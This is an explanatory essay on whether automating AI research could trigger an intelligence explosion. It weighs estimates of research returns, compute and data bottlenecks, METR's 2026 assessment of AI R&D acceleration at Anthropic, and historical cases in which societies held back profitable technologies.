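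In the model used by Li and colleagues, moving a constant share of AI labour to other work, such as safety research, only postpones the singularity. Growth would become exponential instead only if that share rose as capability increased. Under the estimates that Chan and colleagues adopt, the share would have to be about 47% once capability reached ten times today's level and 85% at a thousand times.

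A government could rule out a singularity by imposing a minimum generation time, through a waiting period between models, but growth could still be very fast if the minimum were short. With the same estimates, a three-month minimum would let the logarithm of *A* double about every 6.4 months in the long run. *A* could then go from 100 times its starting level to 10,000 times in about half a year, and to 100 million times half a year later. With a one-year minimum, each of those steps would take about two years. Regulators would first need to know how long a generation takes now, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report it.

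## Do diminishing returns and bottlenecks stop the loop?

In the growth equation, a fully automated research loop speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. Most published estimates of *r* centre above 1, but their ranges are wide enough to allow either outcome. The equation also leaves out most research inputs other than labour, such as computing power for experiments, and a shortage of any of them could hold the loop back even if *r* is high.

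### Estimates of *r*

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. It compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort in each subfield. The central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, so only the language model interval is entirely above 1.

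Other estimates are similarly mixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range for *r* as 1 to 4, and lists a 2024 estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. The chess estimate is useful because chess programs' ratings record progress year by year, whereas Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each subfield. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence on software research inconclusive, but recommends preparing for explosive growth anyway.

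Nobody has a direct count of the labour behind these advances. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each subfield as a stand-in, though Chan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of different authors. Either count misses ideas from outside the subfield, such as the "residual connections" that language models rely on, which owe much to computer vision. If the uncounted fields grew more slowly than the counted ones, the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

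Rising compute probably biases the estimates the other way. Chan and colleagues point out that some software advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improves large training runs but helps small ones relatively little. If we credit all of that improvement to research, we will overestimate what the same research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

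Ho and Whitfill's figures on OpenAI show how much the estimate of *r* can depend on whether compute counts as a research input. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year. If staff are the only input, *r* is about 1.3. If compute makes up two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, total input grew faster for the same efficiency gains, and *r* falls to about 0.96.

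### The 17-month calculation

Chan and colleagues based their figure of 17 months, the time for progress to become ten times as fast after full automation, on the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. These are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.
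2. Growth becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39 doublings, or about 8.5.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software advances now take to double training efficiency.
4. Rounding up to nine doublings gives 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The λ estimate of 1.40 is a reason for caution, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6. The theory caps λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 in earlier estimates unrealistic, and explain that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately. A single average growth rate can at best determine their ratio. The high λ may also mean that the paper counts leave out something that grew alongside them, such as compute.

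The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which the data barely constrain. The table repeats the calculation with other values, keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| Change to the calculation | λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | Ten times as fast after 17 months |
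| Lower λ to 1, keep *r* | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | Ten times as fast after 23 months |
| Lower λ to 1, keep β | 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | Pace hardly changes |
| Lower *r* to 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 119% | Half as fast after 24 months |

Bringing λ down to its theoretical ceiling could therefore add six months or remove the acceleration altogether, depending on what happens to β.

Even an *r* below 1 would not rule out a fast takeoff. The calculation starts from today's pace, but full automation could raise the pace at once, since it would give a company with thousands of researchers the equivalent of millions. Suppose the pace rose tenfold, so the first doubling took two weeks. With *r* at 0.8, each doubling would still take 19% longer than the last, but the first eight would take about seven months in total, compared with three years at today's pace. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that *r*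 mainly describes the long run. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which extends Eth and Davidson's work, gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. If a company's chips are already busy, a million extra researchers may have nothing to run their experiments on. They could still help by choosing experiments more carefully or designing smaller ones.

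Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research output, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when σ is below 1, a software explosion is possible only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion even without AI.

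Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, compute and labour are good substitutes. On this reading of the data, σ is about 2.6, which would allow an explosion.

They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Such experiments become more expensive as the models grow, even while each unit of compute gets cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

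Neither figure is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year with data. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong".

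The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can often use small experiments to predict what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, being able to learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size gives researchers a one-time, thousandfold increase in useful experiments. AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolation to keep the loop accelerating.

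Ho and Whitfill consider the case between the two estimates, with σ equal to 1, where a lack of compute never stops progress completely but weakens the effect of extra labour. They start from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, and after some adjustments take compute's share of research spending to be two-thirds. Labour then counts for only a third as much in the feedback loop, so their estimates of *r* have to be divided by three. This puts all of them below 1, including the 1.89 for language models.

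A σ somewhat below 1 would rule out a singularity but might still allow a fast takeoff. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through an example in which σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress about thirtyfold from today's pace. At that speed, a decade of progress would take four months, although ideas would become harder to find along the way. If σ were close to zero, the same researchers would make almost no difference. The post quotes Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly research depends on both inputs together.

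### Data

AI companies have trained their models mostly on text from the internet and on examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. Human experts may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around the shortage of data. A model generates many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeeded, and the model learns from the results. AI research suits this method fairly well, since a system can change training code and measure whether training became faster. Biology suits it less, because many answers come only from slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data might therefore slow progress in other fields while the research loop keeps running.

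Ho and Whitfill consider how much past software progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would think a software explosion less likely. But AI systems can also filter data, write new problems and build training environments, so they might improve the data themselves. Nobody can say how much data and algorithms each contributed without controlled experiments that vary them separately.

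### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. If nothing can replace the human part, the project goes only ten times as fast, however good the AI is. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that improve slowly come to dominate the total cost.

The human share could fall below 10%, however. At 5%, the maximum speed-up doubles to twentyfold, and at 1% it is a hundredfold. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

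Besides a software loop, that simulation also includes discoveries that spread between fields and economic growth that pays for more research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on a similar model, explains that the model's basic version assumes there are no bottlenecks from tasks only humans can do. It also warns that if the feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth, many decades may pass before output takes off. Chan and colleagues add that there is no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate.

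Tadepalli objects that the standard growth equation treats quantity as a substitute for quality, so that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading researcher. His model separates efficiency (how much research a unit of compute can do on tasks AI can already handle) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do). Explosive progress requires both to improve quickly, because efficiency gains alone leave people as the bottleneck and capability gains alone spread the same compute over more tasks. AI never automates all research in this model, but progress can still explode if the human share shrinks fast enough.

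Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate the pace of automation. He assumed that AI can do every task that would take a human less time than the horizon and none that would take longer, and that the lengths of real research tasks follow the same pattern as those of METR's 96 test tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

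The model has a separate rate of return for each kind of progress, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

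The capability estimate depends on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. But an experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to decide whether a surprising result is worth pursuing. If AI stayed bad at such decisions, time horizons could keep growing while the human share of the work stopped shrinking.

### Training runs and parallel work

Some steps in AI research, especially training runs, take time no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these steps would slow the loop. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving a finished model with further training or better tools, instead of training a new one from scratch. Efficiency gains can also shorten the runs. Whitfill and Wu give the early example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system whose discoveries cut the training time of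 language models by 1%. Training times would have to fall far more than that to keep up with an accelerating loop.

Adding researchers also stops helping at some point, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. The standard equation has no such limit, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill reject this as implausible, since even an infinite team of the best researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a model in which the current state of the technology limits the progress that extra researchers can add.

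In a model like this, the outcome depends on how the maximum growth rate changes as software improves. If it stays the same, progress can be at most exponential. If it falls, progress slows even with unlimited researchers. An explosion is possible only if it keeps rising.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that forecasters who use the standard model can infer from past growth rates whether the loop will explode. Trammell's limit adds another unknown, and forecasters may learn little about it from past data because human research teams may never have been large enough to reach it. An *r* estimated from those teams could then be accurate for thousands of researchers but badly wrong for millions.

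### The sceptics' case

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* combines several of these obstacles. Ideas become harder to find, and a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part. Physical limits and scarce resources constrain hardware. In areas such as chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvements in performance. Thorstad wants supporters of the hypothesis to show that none of these obstacles will end the growth early.

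The best reply on diminishing returns is that the loop can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. In Thorstad's example of computer chips, research effort rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of output, an *r* of roughly 5. That figure overstates the return to labour alone because, as Chan and colleagues note, effort was measured in money and included equipment. Even so, the example shows that research productivity can fall steeply while *r* stays well above 1.

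Thorstad's point about linear performance depends on the measure, since a linear rise in chess ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. His request for evidence that growth will last is a stronger objection. The tenfold speed-up in the 17-month calculation requires software to become about 360 times as efficient while λ and β stay constant. Existing data cannot establish that this would happen, especially once AI does all the research and compute stops growing.

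The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas made a more recent case in a 2026 essay, based on what AI progress costs. They find that progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the one before. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

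Garicano and Imas's conclusion about ideas does not settle whether diminishing returns would stop the loop, since estimates of *r* above 1 already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Rising costs are also hard to interpret, because much of the money pays for bigger training runs. The cost of each gain therefore reflects the price of expanding hardware as well as the difficulty of improving software. In a software explosion, the hardware would stay fixed, so there would be no expansion to pay for. But if past software advances depended on growing hardware, progress might slow once that growth stopped.

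### The most useful measurement

In Tadepalli's model, knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten. The most relevant one uses the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It suggests that, after allowing for better hardware, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, but it is based on only a few models over a short period. AI companies could measure this rate more accurately in their own systems.

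But Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so a high rate of efficiency progress would not be decisive if it depended on a growing supply of chips. The most useful measurement would therefore be the rate of efficiency progress when research labour grows but compute for experiments does not. Ho and Whitfill suggest a related test, in which a company would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improved the software. If groups with little compute did almost as well as the others, the case for a compute bottleneck would be much weaker. If those groups achieved very little, a high *r* in past data would be poor evidence for an explosion. Only a few organisations could run the test at full scale, because checking whether an improvement works in the largest models takes as much compute as training one.

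## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside measurement so far, estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup is probably due to AI. Both estimates are uncertain, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them. Even if they are right, a twofold speedup does not prove that Anthropic has a feedback loop that keeps accelerating.

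### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, the compute used for training, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. The scores included models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

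The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have contributed to progress in both periods.

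The team also made a broader judgement, drawing on evidence it could not publish. Most members think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had not expected a clear acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute.

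### How reliable is the estimate of 1.9?

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

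The comparison also depends on the starting period. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so faster progress on them may not mean faster progress on open-ended work. The best models also already solve nearly everything in many of them, which leaves little room to measure further gains. But the index could also understate the change, since METR saw signs that it had sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

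Much of the case for an acceleration comes from unreleased models. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Newsletter writer thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate.

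Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

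Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to test the most important claims.

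METR took no payment from Anthropic, although the company gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of twice as fast. If the true acceleration is only 1.3 times, AI's 80% share adds about a quarter to the old pace.

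The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. METR found that AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that this could change soon.

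The largest figures come from informal Slack polls of the company's staff, who estimated in October that AI made them about twelve times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the polls little weight, because people had answered quickly and because a gain for one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who finishes an experiment's code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

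People are also poor judges of their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly for its sample size and how it framed its questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Experiments avoid this problem but have become harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR trial from early 2025 in which AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 20% slower. The researchers began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The results therefore left out the people who probably gained most from it. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so the researchers could not reliably measure how long each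 task took.

In September, Anthropic also published an automation index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Six months of data is a weak basis for that forecast, especially if the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate.

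### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules the company sets for itself, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two.

In the private version of its report, Anthropic was less sure that the acceleration was below two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development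 amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own investigation, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been passed already. Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently" meet the threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

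These estimates differ by much less than the error in the measurements. If the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, nobody can tell whether it is above or below two. The answer then depends on who interprets the evidence, and at present that is mainly the company that would have to act on it.

### What public data show

Epoch AI's own index, which covers publicly available models from all the leading companies, shows much less acceleration. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The average since September 2024 is about 14 points a year.

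This does not refute METR's estimate, because the two indexes measure different things. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, which would make its own scores rise faster than the best score in the industry. The public index also leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models.

But progress can nearly double in speed without much help from AI. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. AI systems did little of the research at that time, so most of that acceleration must have had other causes. Some of the acceleration at Anthropic could have had other causes too.

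OpenAI's evidence is also mixed. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

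Real research tasks are a better guide to the feedback loop than general benchmarks, so Naam's reading is evidence against a rapid acceleration. It does not rule out a speed-up, because a test of what a model can do alone doesn't measure the gains from people working with it. Most of the gains METR found at Anthropic came from people working with models.

### Why a twofold speed-up is not an explosion

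Suppose AI doubles a company's pace of progress, and the pace then stays the same. The company now makes as much progress every five years as it used to make in ten, but its progress is no longer accelerating.

Suppose a second company also makes two years' worth of progress in its first year with AI, but its better models then keep doubling the pace. The next two years' worth takes six months, the next three months, then six weeks, then three weeks. This company makes ten years' worth of progress in less than two years.

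After the first year, the two companies would look the same, because each would have made two years of progress. METR found that pace on Anthropic's benchmarks. To tell the companies apart, an observer would need to know whether better models keep raising the pace, and whether they would do so without more compute.

In their model of recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI making AI research faster and AI creating feedback strong enough to sustain further acceleration. AI can speed up research by an amount that depends on how much it helps now, but the research will keep accelerating only if later gains outpace diminishing returns.

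The staff polls at Anthropic illustrate the difference. Ho and Whitfill estimated that labour counts for only a third of research input. If so, making every researcher twelve times as productive with the same compute would multiply total input by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3, which is close to METR's estimate of the overall speed-up. But that weighting also puts Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* below 1, so the extra speed would eventually fade unless compute kept growing. A twelvefold gain in productivity could therefore double the pace of progress without starting an explosion.

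Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the loop in three steps and draws a different lesson from METR's findings about each.

- **From better models to more labour.** Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models seems to have added a great deal of useful labour.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** Anthropic apparently doubled its pace without faster growth in compute. Davidson takes this as evidence against the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck. He still thinks that compute could become a bottleneck later.
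- **From more research effort to better models.** Some of the recent progress came from methods that turned out to be unusually productive, such as reinforcement learning. This suggests that research effort goes a little further than he had thought.

His argument about compute needs some caution, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also use compute for experiments. If Anthropic's supply of experimental compute grew faster, the doubling would be weaker evidence of what labour can achieve alone. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the work, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

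Davidson points out that if extra AI labour did not cause the acceleration, research effort must have become more productive for some other reason. Higher productivity would also strengthen the loop if it lasted, but it might not last if it came from a single new method, such as a better way to use reinforcement learning.

Davidson has become much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks the outcome "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. A decade of progress would then take three to five years, which is too slow for a fast takeoff but would leave institutions much less time to respond.

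## Have societies held back technologies that were possible and profitable?

A strong feedback loop would produce a fast takeoff only if people built it and let it run. Some writers think people are bound to do both. "If an intelligence explosion is possible, it's going to happen," the economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, in November 2026.

Smith assumes that an explosion starts once AI reaches some threshold of ability. Halving the pace of progress would then only delay it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. A complete halt would prevent the explosion, but he doesn't believe anyone could achieve one. He does think people could manage a slowdown if they were frightened enough. He quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning them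 "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Smith's dates cover only the period before the threshold. Slowing research after that point would lengthen the takeoff, so the kind of slowdown Smith considers feasible could stretch a six-month takeoff to a year, even if it didn't prevent it. Vinge's point about competition is harder to answer, because it applies to any limit that a rival could ignore.

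### Competition and choice

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a logic of its own and shapes societies more than their choices shape it. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, several scholars wrote about technology almost as if it had a will. Later historians and sociologists objected that their close studies of how a bicycle or an aeroplane came about showed only people with competing ideas making decisions. Allan Dafoe, now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to reconcile the two views in his doctoral research. He summarised his answer in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

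Dafoe argues that technology opens the door, but "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, a group can live as it likes for a while, but eventually it runs into rivals. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others have to copy it or lose resources to that group.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa rulers, who took power in the early seventeenth century, brought gunmakers under central control and restricted what they made. Lords and villagers kept matchlock guns throughout the period, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says the country forgot how to make firearms. But Japan did fall far behind in weapons, and for about 200 years the sea protected it from the consequences. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within fifteen years Tokugawa rule had collapsed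 and Japan had begun to modernise.

Japan's example supports Dafoe's claim about the long run, but its restraint still lasted two centuries. The pressure to adopt new technology also varies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that leaders speed up adoption when they fear attack or coercion, and that the level of competition depends on the structure of the international system. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though warnings about losing ground to an adversary still influence governments. If he is right about the mechanism, restraint should be hardest where a technology quickly gives a large advantage to rivals that adopt it.

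### Five cases of restraint

**Cloned and gene-edited babies.** In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and dozens of countries then banned cloning human babies. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet in nearly thirty years nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Law and public disapproval are part of the reason, but few doctors or parents would accept the odds either, since Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts.

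Germline editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on to later generations, is technically easier. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, points out that countries barely pursue genetic changes to humans, although these might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement holds them back. Any advantage would take about twenty years to arrive, because the edited children would have to grow up first. Countries have probably given up little so far by holding back, since doctors can already test embryos for many inherited diseases. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) dates the restraint on germline editing only to about 2017, compared with the 1990s for cloning.

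In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, which joined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules matched to each experiment's risk and a ban on the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the dangers came to seem smaller.

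*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) calls these measures effective and claims that everyone observed the moratorium. The later rules were followed less strictly, and in 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the Institutes had not yet approved. The episode set the field back little, and genetically engineered insulin was on sale by 1982. Asilomar is good evidence that a small scientific community can pause for some months when it expects to resume, but weak evidence that it could give up a profitable technology.

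**Nuclear power.** Many governments have blocked nuclear power stations or made them very expensive. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety regulation, although high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity also hurt the industry in the 1970s. AI Impacts' estimates of what countries gave up range from about $1 billion to tens of billions of dollars a year, plus thousands of lives, largely because they burned more coal.

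The restraint was local, and France went on building reactors while Italy stopped. But it also slowed the technology's development, because engineers usually learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction. AI Impacts argues that with fewer plants and fewer small experiments after that, the industry learned more slowly and reactors stayed uncompetitive in many places.

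**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve production in about a decade, and later agreed to phase it out almost entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations joined. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer countries have paid billions of dollars to help poorer ones switch.

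A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Scientists could also detect cheating. When factories in eastern China secretly resumed production in the 2010s, scientists noticed the gas in the atmosphere, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. Of the five cases, this is the clearest success at stopping a profitable product worldwide, but users could buy substitutes.

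The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones and saw little military use for germs. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling them, but it created no inspectors. Most countries seem to have kept the ban. The Soviet Union, which had helped to launch the treaty, broke it for well over a decade, secretly expanding its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992.

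### What the cases prove

These cases refute the claim that people build whatever they can as fast as they can. Grace adds others. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Some technologies are delayed even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. She also criticises treating a temporary delay as if it were no delay.

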